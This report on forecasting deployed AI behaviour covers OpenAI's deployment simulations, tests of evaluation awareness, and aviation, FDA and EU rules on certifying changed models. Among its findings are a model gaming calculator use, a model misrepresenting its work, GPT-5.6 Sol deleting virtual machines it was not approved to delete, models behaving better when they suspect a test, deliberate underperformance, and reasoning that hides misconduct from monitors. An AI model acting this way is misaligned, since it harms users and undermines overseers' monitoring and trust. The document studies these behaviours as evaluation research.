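
forecast ÷ real rate = (forecast ÷ replay rate) × (replay rate ÷ real rate)

The first factor on the right is the prefix error and the second is the environment error. The two can cancel. If the environment halves the rate of a fault and the old conversations double it, the forecast will be exactly right by luck.

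For GPT-5.4, the largest prefix error was about 2.5. Calculator hacking had a total error of about 21, so its environment error must have been at least 8. The researchers suspect this was mainly because they generated the simulated replies through a different system from the one that serves ChatGPT. They say they have since corrected this. A large environment error is more encouraging for the method than a large prefix error would have been, because engineers can make a simulation more faithful but have no way to keep users asking the same questions as before.

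Replaying a model on its own conversations shows how large a difference the comparison method produces when the model has not changed. A retraining baseline serves the same purpose.

Real rates of misbehaviour also changed while a model was in use, and for a typical kind of misbehaviour they varied more during that time than they changed between one model and the next. Changes in how people used ChatGPT could have caused this, but so could OpenAI's occasional changes to its standing instructions. The researchers had sampled conversations from a long period and later concluded that the most recent ones would probably have given better forecasts.

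### Can the model tell that it is being tested?

The researchers measured GPT-5.2's evaluation awareness in three ways. They asked a separate copy of the model whether a conversation came from a test or from real use. They also searched the model's reasoning for statements that someone was testing its alignment, and for metagaming, which OpenAI defines as reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the situation described to the model. A model that obeys an instruction because a hidden monitor might catch it disobeying is metagaming, even if it never considers whether it is in a test.

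| Source of conversations | Classed as a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Deployment simulation | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| Four tests of ability | 98.89% to 100% | 0% | 0.84% to 29.06% |

Traditional tests were easy to spot from their format, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py". Many of the real conversations that the model mistook for tests came from people trying out its abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

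The simulated conversations resemble real ones because everything except the last reply is real. In this experiment, though, GPT-5.2 continued its own conversations. In an actual forecast, the earlier replies come from an older model, and the candidate model might detect that they differ from what it would have written.

GPT-5.2 mentioned alignment tests less often in simulation than in real use. In a forum discussion of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, one commenter suggested that this was because a simulation with simplified tools would produce fewer of the tool errors and other surprises that make a model suspect it is being tested.

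Developers can't expect evaluation awareness to go away by itself. OpenAI reports that during a part of o3's training aimed only at improving its abilities, the share of alignment tests in which the model mentioned being tested rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent. After later safety training, metagaming on one test fell from 54.9 to 2.7 per cent, but the researchers could not tell whether the model had stopped metagaming or had only stopped putting it into words.

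### Simulating a model that uses tools

An ordinary chat can be continued from its text alone, but a coding agent reads files, runs commands and contacts other computers. Those files and computers may have changed by the time of the simulation. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems would also risk causing the harm the test is meant to forecast.

OpenAI's solution is to have a second language model imitate the tools. When the candidate issues a command, the second model writes a plausible response. It gets four kinds of help:

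- the original conversation, including what the tools returned at the time
- a copy of the code as it was then, in an isolated environment where it can run commands
- a searchable collection of past commands and responses
- access to some network services that lets it read but not change anything

The researchers tried this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI's own staff had used Codex with GPT-5.4. GPT-5.5 continued the sessions with simulated tools, and a judge based on GPT-5.4 had to pick the real continuation from a pair of one real and one simulated. Without the extra help, the judge picked the simulated one 11.6 per cent of the time. With all four kinds of help, the figure was 49.5 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

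The result depends on the judge, however. When OpenAI later used the newer GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge, simulated sessions won only 42 per cent of the time for GPT-5.6 Sol and 42.6 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. The candidate models had also changed, so the stronger judge may not fully explain the lower rates, but a newer model may be able to detect a simulation that an older one can't distinguish from reality.

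### Forecasts for GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI has also applied the method to newer models. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026), published before the study, called the method experimental and warned that its estimates sometimes had significant biases. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI therefore compared two simulations, in which GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol continued the same conversations. Errors in the environment that affect both models equally cancel out in this comparison.

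In the GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI forecast about the same overall rate of prohibited content as before, with sexual content rising from 0.05 to 0.07 per cent of replies. It also forecast that Sol would misrepresent its work about 30 per cent less often, and found no calculator hacking. OpenAI counted a change as significant if chance would produce one that large less than 10 per cent of the time. At that threshold, twenty comparisons would produce about two false alarms on average, and OpenAI did not correct for this.

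Replaying GPT-5.5 on its own conversations gave a median environment error of 1.2 for prohibited content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. Several of the misaligned-behaviour errors were too large to be due to chance, so the problem behind the worst forecasts for GPT-5.4 partly remained.

OpenAI did not complete the fifth step for GPT-5.5 because it had changed the simulation so much that it could no longer compare the published forecasts fairly with the real rates. It promised to make the comparison possible for future models. OpenAI had good reason to improve the simulation, but it could have kept the old version running long enough to score its forecasts.

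Monitoring of staff use provided a check on the forecast for OpenAI's internal coding work. The simulation suggested that GPT-5.6 Sol would take seriously misaligned actions more often than GPT-5.5, and the monitoring found increases of similar size. In one case a user had approved the deletion of three virtual machines. Sol could not find them, so it chose three others and ran a destructive clean-up on those without asking. The forecast had an advantage, though, because some of the replayed sessions came from staff using an earlier version of Sol.

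For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI simulated 54,218 internal coding tasks. Its monitor flagged 34 of Astra's continuations as seriously misaligned, compared with 73 of Sol's. Chance is unlikely to explain a difference that large, but two other factors might contribute to it.

Astra may have behaved better because it suspected a test. Its reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6 per cent of the simulated tasks, against 2.8 per cent for Sol and 0.76 per cent in the original sessions, which came from several models. OpenAI does not give Astra's rate in real use, so it is unclear how much of the higher rate is due to the simulation and how much to the model. When OpenAI left out the tasks in which either model showed such awareness, Astra still had about 57 per cent fewer serious flags than Sol. This would not exclude tasks in which Astra suspected a test without saying so, but the result makes evaluation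 awareness less likely to be the main explanation. Astra's rate in the simulation was also far lower than in artificial tests by Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, where it mentioned being tested in 41 to 51 per cent of samples.

The number of flags could also have fallen partly because the monitor missed more of Astra's misbehaviour. It relies on the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning is less likely than Sol's to reveal misconduct.

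### Public conversations as a substitute

OpenAI validated the method on its own models with its own graders, and outsiders can't repeat the main experiment because the conversations are private. They can try the method on public data such as WildChat, a collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. WildChat's users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for letting researchers publish their chats.

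OpenAI's researchers had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write the last reply in 100,000 WildChat conversations. The average error against the real ChatGPT rates was 2.44, compared with 1.75 when using recent private data. The WildChat results correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9 per cent of cases, where guessing would get 50. Outsiders would usually have to grade replies without seeing the models' reasoning, and hiding it from the grader raised the error for misaligned behaviour from 2.5 to 3.1.

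Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the test to five OpenAI models. WildChat conversations reproduced GPT-5.1's calculator hacking at a rate similar to its real rate, although they took place before anyone had seen that behaviour. But prediction errors for the six faults most closely tied to tools and long tasks were about 37 times as large as for the other faults. About two-thirds of the conversations had at most two user messages, and 3 per cent consisted only of a greeting, so they contain little of the work that people now give to agents.

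Sheahan and Carroll also ranked 15 models from four companies, using GPT-5.4 to judge their replies to 10,000 WildChat prompts. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates scenarios meant to provoke serious misbehaviour. The two rankings agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 pairs of models. This may be because ordinary chats reveal something about how a model behaves when the stakes are high, or because Petri's overall score mostly reflects everyday faults. Sheahan and Carroll don't know which explanation is right. They acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models. Using o3 as the judge hardly changed the ranking, but o3 is also from OpenAI.

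### Rare failures, graders and new abilities

The simulation can't measure failures too rare to turn up in the sample. OpenAI puts the limit in its experiments at about 1 in 200,000 messages. If a catastrophic failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a simulation of one million has about a 10 per cent chance of containing a single case or more. OpenAI's monitor found no sign of a broader misaligned plan in Astra's 54,218 simulated tasks, which is compatible with a true rate as high as 1 in 18,000.

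Testers could improve their odds of seeing a failure by sampling risky conversations more heavily and then correcting for it. For example, if they include conversations about weapons at 50 times the normal rate, they should count each failure in them as a fiftieth of a failure. This works only if they know which conversations are risky.

The forecasts also depend on the graders. OpenAI uses the same graders before and after release, so one that misses half of all lies will do so both times, and the forecast can look accurate even though both figures are too low. The forecasts also cover only behaviour that the auditors recognise as a fault. Replayed conversations could have exposed the flattery in the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, but only if someone had counted flattery as a fault.

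Finally, old conversations contain what people asked an older model to do. Few people would have asked GPT-5.2 to work alone for two days, so its conversations could not show how a successor would behave on the second day. All the models in the main study belonged to one series and did broadly similar work, and the researchers caution against assuming that the forecasts would hold after a large jump in capability.

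## Aviation, medical devices and the EU code: rules for testing one model and using another

When OpenAI applied earlier test results to the launched version of o3-mini, it decided for itself that the two checkpoints were similar enough. Makers of aircraft systems and medical devices have to convince a regulator, and under an EU code, developers of the most advanced AI models must justify such a decision in writing. The rules vary in how much the model used may differ from the one tested. European aviation guidance covers a converted copy of the tested model. American guidance on medical devices also allows for a retrained model, and the EU code allows for an entirely different one, provided it is no more dangerous than the model tested.

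### Aviation: the trained model and the copy on the aircraft

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) decides whether aircraft and their equipment may fly. In its *Concept Paper: guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, EASA distinguishes the trained model, which engineers build and test on the ground, from the inference model, which runs on the aircraft's hardware. One of the paper's examples is a visual landing guidance system. Engineers might train its neural network on a rack of graphics chips and then run it on a single small processor on board.

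To turn the trained model into the deployed one, engineers freeze the weights, delete everything used only for training and save the model in a format that the onboard software can read. They may also optimise it, for example by switching to simpler arithmetic. EASA expects the manufacturer to list every step and confirm that none should change the model's behaviour beyond tolerances identified beforehand. If an optimisation changes behaviour more than that, the manufacturer has to move that optimisation back to the training stage and verify the changed model there. Quantization to 4 bits would often need this treatment, given how many answers it changed in the tests by Dutta and colleagues.

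The manufacturer then has to check the inference model itself:

- It verifies that conversion has not damaged the properties the model was meant to keep, for example by repeating a test and getting the same results, or by mathematical proof.
- It measures performance on the test data and explains any difference in how it measured the trained model.
- It tests the model with small disturbances, such as sensor noise, and in adverse conditions, such as snow or fog.
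- It tests the model on the target hardware, and again when connected to the aircraft's sensors.

If the manufacturer does some of this checking on other hardware, it must also assess whether differences between the machines, such as their mathematical libraries, could change the model's behaviour. A difference of this kind caused Anthropic's compiler fault, which dropped the most probable word on some chips. EASA adds that existing aviation guidance does not cover graphics chips, partly because the timing of their operations can vary.

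The concept paper is not binding, but EASA can refer to it in individual certification projects and is basing its formal rules on this version, Issue 02. In November 2025 EASA proposed a first set of detailed specifications in response to the EU's AI Act, and comments closed in March 2026. According to Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, the agency had not published its responses as of September, and a second proposal was still to come.

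### Exact and approximate copies

SAE International and EUROCAE are preparing an industry standard to go with such rules, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. According to their 2025 presentation, existing standards are not enough because engineers can trace the source code of ordinary software back to the functions it has to perform, but cannot do this with the details of a learned model.

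Valot, Fabre and colleagues at Airbus Helicopters and the research centre ONERA interpreted the draft standard in *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* in September 2025, before the standard's publication. On their reading, the installed model must reproduce the trained model's observed behaviour so that the manufacturer need not repeat all the earlier checks. The standard therefore requires an unambiguous description of the model, covering every operation and how the operations fit together. The draft lets manufacturers decide how closely the installed model must match the trained one, and Valot and colleagues propose a way to justify either an exact or an approximate match.

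An exact copy gives bit-for-bit the same output as the trained model for every test input. To allow this, the description must specify the number format, the order of every addition and which part of the processor carries out each step, because each of these affects rounding. A manufacturer could also rebuild the training software's arithmetic from scratch, but this is very expensive and works for only one version of that software.

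For an approximate copy, the manufacturer needs a tolerance, which it can calculate from the requirement. Let R be the largest error that the designer allows, E the trained model's largest error on the test data, and ε the largest difference between the outputs of the trained and installed models. The installed model is certain to meet the requirement on the test data if:

ε ≤ R − E

Suppose a landing system is allowed to misjudge its height by at most 5 metres, and the trained model is never wrong by more than 3.8 metres in the tests. The installed model may then differ from the trained one by up to 1.2 metres, which is the tolerance, ε. If the trained model only just meets the requirement, ε is zero and the copy must be exact. The tolerance therefore depends on how much error the landing system is allowed, and a manufacturer can't widen it to accept a copy that turned out badly.

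Other measures of error need more care. For the average squared error, Valot and colleagues set aside an allowance of ε² + 2ε × |bias|, where the bias is the trained model's average error. This is too small when errors cancel out. If the trained model's estimate is 1 metre too high in one test and 1 metre too low in another, its bias is zero and its average squared error is 1. A copy that is out by a further 0.1 metres in the same direction each time has an average squared error of 1.21, but the formula allows for only 1.01. Replacing the bias with the average size of the errors would correct this. For models that sort inputs into classes, there is no simple formula, so the team tries different values of ε and records how far accuracy could fall.

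Valot and colleagues found in their industrial examples that installed models could keep the verified properties even at reduced numerical precision. They also note that the draft standard and EASA's paper cover only models that finish learning before use, and only in functions whose failure falls into aviation's least critical categories.

### Medical devices: approving a retrained model in advance

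A manufacturer that wants to make a significant change to a medical device in the United States generally needs a new authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). That suits a device that rarely changes, but an AI model may need retraining every year, so the FDA accepts predetermined change control plans. The manufacturer describes future changes in its original application and, once the FDA has authorised them, can make them without applying again (Ropes & Gray, *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for AI-Enabled Device*, 2024).

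The FDA finalised its guidance on these plans in December 2024, replacing a draft from April 2023. The current version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (FDA, 2025), is dated August 2025. It covers all AI-enabled device software, whereas the draft covered only machine learning, as Baumhardt's *Small Change* (2025) points out.

Vecchione writes in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan* that a plan should contain the planned modifications, the methods for developing, validating and introducing them, and an assessment of their impact. The manufacturer therefore decides how it will test a retrained model before that model exists.

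Suppose a company sells software that marks suspected strokes on brain scans. Its plan could work like this:

1. **Modification.** Once a year, the company will retrain the same network with scans from additional hospitals.
2. **Validation.** The retrained model must find at least 92 per cent of the strokes in 400 scans that no version has trained on. It must also raise false alarms on no more than 10 per cent of healthy scans. If it fails either test, the old model stays in use.
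3. **Impact.** The company explains how retraining could do harm, for example by making the model worse on an older type of scanner, and tests each type separately.

The company can release a retrained model straight to hospitals if it finds 93 per cent of strokes and raises false alarms on 8 per cent of healthy scans, but not if it finds only 91 per cent of strokes, even if it hardly ever raises a false alarm. The company needs a new authorisation to make the software detect tumours as well, because the plan does not cover that change. It would also need one to lower the pass mark to 90 per cent after a year of poor results.

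When a procedure is approved in advance, its details are very important. A retrained model that really finds 90 per cent of strokes has about a 10 per cent chance of reaching 92 per cent on 400 scans by luck. If the company may retrain and test again after each failure, with fresh scans each time, there is about a 40 per cent chance that at least one of five such models will pass. A sound plan would therefore limit the number of attempts or raise the pass mark to allow for chance.

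The FDA trusts the process that produces the models. Shankar and colleagues found a similar trust among engineers who retrain their models often, but those engineers can change their process whenever they like.

### The EU code: "similarly safe or safer" models

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most advanced ones. Developers can meet these duties by following a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the relevant part, whose drafters assumed it would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. According to InfoCom's *Η ΕΕ παρουσιάζει σχέδιο δράσης για AI και κυβερνοασφάλεια* (2026), the European Commission would enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models from 2 August 2026.

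A company that signs the Code agrees to assess the risks of each model before putting it on the market, usually with the help of independent evaluators. It may skip some of this work if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The company compares the models separately for each risk, so it could skip some work on biological weapons but not on cyberattacks.

A model can serve as a reference if it meets three conditions:

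- The company put it on the market before the Code's publication. Alternatively, the company completed a full assessment, found the risks acceptable and sent its report to the EU's AI Office.
- The company has enough visibility into the model's design, abilities, tendencies and safeguards. The Code assumes this for a company's own models. For anyone else's, it assumes this only if the company has everything it would need for a full assessment, including the weights.
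- There is no other good reason to think that the model's risks are unacceptable.

The new model has to meet three more:

- The company foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm in question.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference on up-to-date, lightweight benchmarks, "within a negligible margin of error". The benchmarks must cover both general ability and the abilities relevant to the risk. The company may disregard small increases that do not materially raise the risk.
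- The company knows of no difference in abilities, tendencies or safeguards that could foreseeably make the risk materially greater, and has no other good reason to suspect such an increase.

If the new model qualifies, the company does not have to hire independent evaluators for that risk or give outsiders free access for testing after release. If the model qualifies for every risk the company has identified, the company can also skip the six-monthly update of its report. The company still has to justify the comparison to the AI Office. If the reference model later loses its status, the company has six months to find another or do the work it skipped.

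These conditions limit danger but don't require the two models to be similar. A distilled model that scores 20 points below its teacher on everything easily meets the benchmark condition, although it is a poor copy. That is reasonable for dangerous abilities, where a weaker model is usually safer. But a model can also score low because it refuses to answer or because it deliberately does badly, as GPT-6 Astra did when OpenAI told it to.

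The benchmark condition also covers only abilities. Kadadekar's compressed copies wrote as well as the originals but refused far fewer harmful requests, and they could have met this condition. The last condition, on "known differences", would have covered the loss of refusals only if the company had measured it or could have foreseen it, so that condition is weak when a company has little incentive to look for differences.

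The margin of error also needs a clearer definition. Suppose a new model is exactly as able as the reference, and chance alone decides which scores higher on each of ten benchmarks. The new model will score higher on at least one of them about 99.9 per cent of the time, so without some margin almost no model would qualify. But the Code also calls for "a sufficiently wide safety margin" to allow for uncertainty, which should make the comparison stricter. Companies can reduce this conflict by using longer benchmarks, because chance affects their scores less.

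In October 2026 the European Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a study of how to interpret another part of the Code, with a detailed checklist. A similar study of the margins would be useful.

Reference models released before the Code are another weak point, because nobody needs to have assessed them by its standards. This matters less each year for flagship models, which usually score well above anything released in early 2025, but it matters more for small, cheap models, which might only now be reaching that level.

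### What each set of rules compares

| | Aviation | Medical devices | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the rules compare | installed model with the trained model it came from | changed model with the tests in the authorised plan | new model with a reference model, for each risk |
| Who sets the tolerance | manufacturer, from the system's requirements | manufacturer, with the FDA's approval in advance | developer, which justifies it to the AI Office |
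| Can a retrained model use the earlier approval? | no, it needs its own verification | yes, if the plan covers it | partly, if it is similarly safe or safer |
| Status in late 2026 | guidance, with binding rules in preparation | final guidance | voluntary code for meeting legal duties |

None of the three sets a single numerical tolerance for all models. Doing so would make little sense, since an error of 1 metre might be harmless at cruising height and dangerous just above a runway. The important difference is when someone outside the company can object. The FDA reviews the pass mark before the company knows the result, while the AI Office may receive the developer's reasoning only when the model goes on sale, or up to 15 working days later.

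Aviation rules are the strictest about retraining. The tolerance for conversion applies to a trained model and its own copy, so a manufacturer that retrains the network must verify the new model. This caution is justified, given how much D'Amour and colleagues' retrained models differed on unfamiliar inputs. An FDA plan can deal with such differences only if its tests include unfamiliar inputs that reveal them.

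The EU code's glossary, in the Future of Life Institute's edition, allows one "model" to have many versions, with different training, tools or safeguards. But when a company compares a model with a reference, each version counts separately. The company must also update its report if further post-training, new tools or more computing power materially change what the model can do, and it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. Under these rules, a company in OpenAI's position with o1 could not simply apply the old results to the later checkpoint. It would have to decide whether that checkpoint was materially more capable than the tested one.

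### Could the aviation rules work for language models?

Developers of language models could adopt the rules on conversion with few changes. They could list every step between the tested weights and the live service, then repeat their tests on the production hardware. Setting a tolerance is harder because rounding can change the wording of an answer.

If a model always picks the word with the highest score, and the top two scores differ by d, it will still pick the same word after conversion as long as every score changes by less than d/2. In the earlier example, "can" scored 1.32 and "cannot" 1.24, so the tolerance was 0.04. Rounding changed the two scores by 0.22 and 0.16, both more than the tolerance. When the top two words tie exactly, as they sometimes did in Felicio's tests, the tolerance is zero. For a long answer, only an exact copy of the model is sure to produce the same text.

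A developer can avoid this problem by applying the tolerance to a rate of behaviour instead of to individual words. If a model must refuse at least 97 per cent of a fixed set of harmful requests and the tested version refuses 98.5 per cent, the developer can allow conversion to lower that rate by up to 1.5 points. This is the same subtraction as for the landing system. The tolerance covers only the behaviour that the developer chose to measure, so a copy could pass and still be ruder or less honest than the tested version.

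Specifying what the original model should do is harder. EASA expects a manufacturer to define the conditions in which its system will operate and to test every pair of them, such as fog with a low sun. Six conditions with five possible values each give 375 pairs, which is a manageable number. Nobody has a comparable list for a chatbot, because its users can raise any subject in any order. The blog post *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026) describes the list of conditions as EASA's substitute for tracing each output to a requirement, so a chatbot without such a list lacks much of the argument for its safety.

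A test that only checks whether a converted model matches the original will not catch faults they share. For example, an exact conversion of GPT-4o's April 2025 update would have passed such a test even though it flattered its users.

Developers have something like written requirements for their models. The EU code makes them report the principles a model should follow, how it should rank conflicting instructions and which subjects it should refuse. Testers can fairly easily set a pass mark for refusing the listed subjects, but setting one for "be honest" is much harder because people disagree about whether a tactful answer is dishonest.

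Another of EASA's objectives is that a manufacturer using an off-the-shelf model should deactivate the functions it does not need. This would be hard to do with a language model. Conventional software often keeps a function in a separate module, which an engineer can switch off, but a language model's ability to write poetry, for example, is spread through weights that it also uses for other tasks. A developer can block poems with a filter but can't easily remove the ability.

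The approach is more promising when a language model has one narrow job. EASA's examples include a system that suggests radio frequencies to pilots. If a language model did this, its manufacturer could require each suggestion to match the controller's instruction, and could list the accents, noise levels and phrases to test. The same weights in an open-ended assistant would have no such clear requirement.

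In mid-2026, EASA consulted on Proposed Issue 03, a new version of its concept paper that covers reinforcement learning and systems that work without a person present (EASA, 2026). According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, the proposal also brings large language models into scope and would allow off-the-shelf ones only under strict limits on how critical their task is.

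## What resemblance metrics can and cannot show

Two models can look almost identical by one measure and very different by another. In OpenAI's deployment simulation, the forecast rate of calculator hacking for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2. Suppose a development model has the first rate and a production model has the second, both answer the same 100,000 prompts, and the production model fails wherever the development model does. On average, 33.5 prompts would then get a faulty reply from one model but not the other. The models would agree on whether the reply is faulty for 99.97 per cent of prompts, even though the fault is about 21 times as common in the production model.

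Agreement is high because nearly all replies from both models are free of the fault. Agreement may matter most to a company that wants its software to keep working after an update, but a company that wants to know how many users will encounter the fault has to compare the two rates.

### Agreement beyond chance

Accurate models agree often even if they have little else in common. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two models that are each right 90 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, both are right on 81 per cent of questions and both are wrong on 1 per cent. Agreement of 82 per cent would therefore be no evidence of resemblance.

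Error consistency corrects for this. It counts two models as agreeing when both are right or both are wrong:

k = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two models agree on 94 per cent of questions, k is 0.12 divided by 0.18, or about 0.67. A score of 0 means they agree no more often than they would by chance, and 1 means they fail on exactly the same questions. In the calculator example, chance agreement is 99.963 per cent and observed agreement is 99.967 per cent, so k is only about 0.09.

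Error overlap is a simpler metric that divides the number of inputs on which both models fail by the number on which at least one fails. In the calculator example it is 1.7 divided by 35.2, or about 5 per cent. *Generative Modeling of Weights* (Zeng, Yin and colleagues, 2025) used it to check whether image classifiers generated by AI were new or copied from existing ones. The paper also measured the distance between models' weights, but models with identical outputs can have different weights, because swapping two units in a layer, along with their connections, doesn't change the output.

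Error consistency and error overlap both show the difference that plain agreement misses, but measuring them reliably takes many replies. Even in a sample of 100,000, the development model would typically have only one or two faulty replies, so both scores would vary widely between samples.

Error consistency also treats two different wrong answers as agreement. Goel and colleagues therefore propose CAPA, which applies the same correction for chance to the probabilities that models assign to each option. However, even an exact copy of a model can get a low CAPA score, which is a drawback when comparing a development model with a production model. If a model gives the right option a probability of 70 per cent on every two-option question, its observed agreement with an exact copy is 0.7² + 0.3², or 0.58. Chance agreement is also 0.58, so the score is 0. A developer who uses CAPA should first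 measure the development model's score against itself.

Goel and colleagues also found that AI judges give higher scores to models that resemble them. Across nine judges, the correlation between scores and similarity averaged 0.84, and part of the relationship remained after they controlled for accuracy. If a production model resembles the judge more than the development model did, it could score higher than the development model even if its answers are no better.

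### Similarity inside the models

A developer with access to both models can also compare their internal representations, the numbers that each layer produces for a given input. It can't compare these numbers one by one, because two training runs may store the same information in different units. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, solved this with centered kernel alignment, or CKA:

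1. Give both models the same examples and record the numbers that one layer of each model produces.
2. For each model separately, calculate how similar these numbers are for every pair of examples.
3. Compare the two resulting tables of similarities.

Let X and Y hold the two layers' numbers, with one row for each example and each column adjusted to average zero. The formula is:

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

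The double bars mean the square root of the sum of the squared entries. If each layer has only one unit, CKA is the squared correlation between the two units. Suppose one unit produces −1, 0 and 1 for three prompts. CKA is 1 if the other unit produces −2, 0 and 2, and 0.25 if it produces −1, 1 and 0.

Kornblith and colleagues showed that CKA could match the corresponding layers of networks trained from different random weights, which earlier measures had failed to do. This makes CKA useful for finding where in a network a change has occurred, but it is less useful for predicting how much the model's behaviour has changed.

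*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) provides the most direct evidence. It trained ten copies of each model with different seeds and tested whether 24 measures of internal similarity could predict how much two copies' output probabilities differed. In its main examples, CKA's correlation with the output difference was 0.58 for a model of network data, 0.48 for a language model and 0.30 for an image model. No measure did best everywhere. CKA ranked first overall for language models, eighth for image models and eleventh for network data. Correlations this size can support a suspicion that two models differ, but they are too weak to replace testing the outputs.

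*The System Prompt Illusion* (2026) found a stronger relationship across 17 language models. Models whose representations changed more deeply under different standing instructions also tended to vary their wording more, with a rank correlation of 0.76. However, the experiment compared each model with itself under different instructions, not with a later version.

By contrast, *Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026), which compared language models from eight families on 800 problems, found higher similarity when models disagreed. CKA averaged 0.951 when two models gave different answers and 0.906 when they gave the same one. Problem difficulty may partly explain this, because representations tended to be more similar on hard problems, and models probably disagree more often on those. In mathematics, however, similarity was lower on hard problems than on easy ones.

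Usama and Chang also found that models with random weights had a higher CKA than trained ones (0.864 versus 0.612), so much of a high score can come from the models' design. In the trained models, CKA was 0.875 in the layers before the point where a simple test could first predict whether the answer would be right, but only 0.274 in the later layers. A developer who compared only early layers could miss a large difference in how two models use the same information. These figures may exaggerate the problem, because a development model and its successor usually have more in common than models from different companies.

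Mathematical results explain why two models can be similar in their representations but not in their behaviour, or the reverse. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) proved that two models can give almost the same output probabilities while their representations remain very different. A low internal similarity score therefore doesn't prove that two models behave differently. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) proved that two representations containing the same information about the input can support the same answers to any task that depends on the input, assuming the rest of each model extracts that information perfectly. Real models may not, so two models could represent a dangerous request in the same way, and one could refuse it while the other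 answers.

### Maps of behaviour

Outsiders can usually see only the text a model produces. *Mapping and Measuring the Behavioral Evolution of Large Language Models* (Qiao, Ding and Fan, 2026) used only such text to compare 32 models from six families. Each model answered the same 10,000 prompts. An embedding model then converted each reply into a list of 4,096 numbers, so that replies with similar meanings had similar lists. The distance between two models was the average distance between their replies to the same prompt. The researchers used these distances to draw a map on which similar models lie close together.

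For 21 of the 32 models, the nearest neighbour came from the same family. The distances between families also shrank over time, so a production model may now resemble its development model partly because recent models resemble one another. A developer could allow for this by measuring the production model's distance to an unrelated model as well.

The map is a poor guide to whether one model can replace another. The closest pair, at a distance of 6.8, was GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4.1 mini, which were released more than two years apart. Even if calculator hacking moved a reply by 100 units, more than the average distance between GPT-2 and the other models, it would change the average distance between the two models by only about 0.03 at the example's rates. The embedding model processes at most 1,024 tokens, so a fault near the end of a long reply would not affect the measured distance. Qiao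 and colleagues collected one reply per prompt, so part of each distance comes from random variation in wording.

Two agents can sound alike but differ considerably in what they do, so comparing their text is not enough to describe even their ordinary behaviour. *When Agents Look the Same* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 models on customer-service tasks. It compared only optional steps, such as looking up a booking before cancelling a flight, because every agent that succeeds must call the cancellation tool. Similarity in wording and similarity in tool use correlated at only 0.49.

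### A bound on how far outputs can differ

Qiao and colleagues' August 2026 paper also contains a theorem about when two models must behave alike:

average output difference ≤ η + √(κ₁ε₁/2) + √(κ₂ε₂/2)

The output difference is the total variation between the two models' possible replies, averaged over the prompts people use. It limits how much more common any kind of reply can be in one model than in the other. The other terms are:

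- **η (target difference):** how far apart the behaviours are that the two models' training aimed for, also measured by total variation.
- **ε (excess loss):** how far each model falls short of its own target, measured by KL divergence.
- **κ (coverage):** the largest factor by which any kind of prompt is more common in use than in training.

If two models have the same target, so that η is 0, and each has a κ of 10 and an ε of 0.001, the bound is about 0.14. This allows a fault to be 14 percentage points more common in one model than in the other. To guarantee a difference no larger than the 33.5 per 100,000 in the calculator example, ε would have to be about 180,000 times smaller. Even an ε of 0.001 is optimistic for long replies, because the loss adds up over every token.

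The theorem explains why two models can come to behave alike despite different designs. It is not yet a practical test, because Qiao and colleagues did not measure any of the three quantities. For a model with post-training, it is an assumption that a single target exists. If people use the model for something its training never covered, κ has no upper limit and neither does the bound.

### The measures compared

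| Measure | What it needs | What it detects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative prediction difference: average gap between predictions, divided by their mean | numerical predictions | unstable estimates for individual cases | which prediction is right; whether the ranking changed |
| Churn: share of inputs with different answers | both models' answers | changed decisions | whether a change is good or bad; changes in confidence |
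| Flips: share of answers that switch between right and wrong | correct answers | gains and losses that cancel out in the average | changes from one wrong answer to another |
| KL divergence: average logarithm of the ratio between probabilities | output probabilities | small shifts in the choice of words | whether the changed words matter |
| Total variation: half the sum of the absolute differences in probability | output probabilities | how many word choices are likely to change | whether the changed words matter |
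| Two-sample test: matches within each set of answers, compared with matches between the sets | text alone | a general difference in outputs | its cause and whether it does harm; rare faults |
| Ratio of fault rates: larger rate divided by smaller | a grader and many replies | a change in a known fault | faults that nobody has listed |
| Error consistency or CAPA: agreement corrected for chance | correct answers; for CAPA, also probabilities | mistakes in common | rare faults in small samples |
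| Error overlap: shared failures divided by all failures | correct answers or a grader | failures on the same inputs | how often each model fails |
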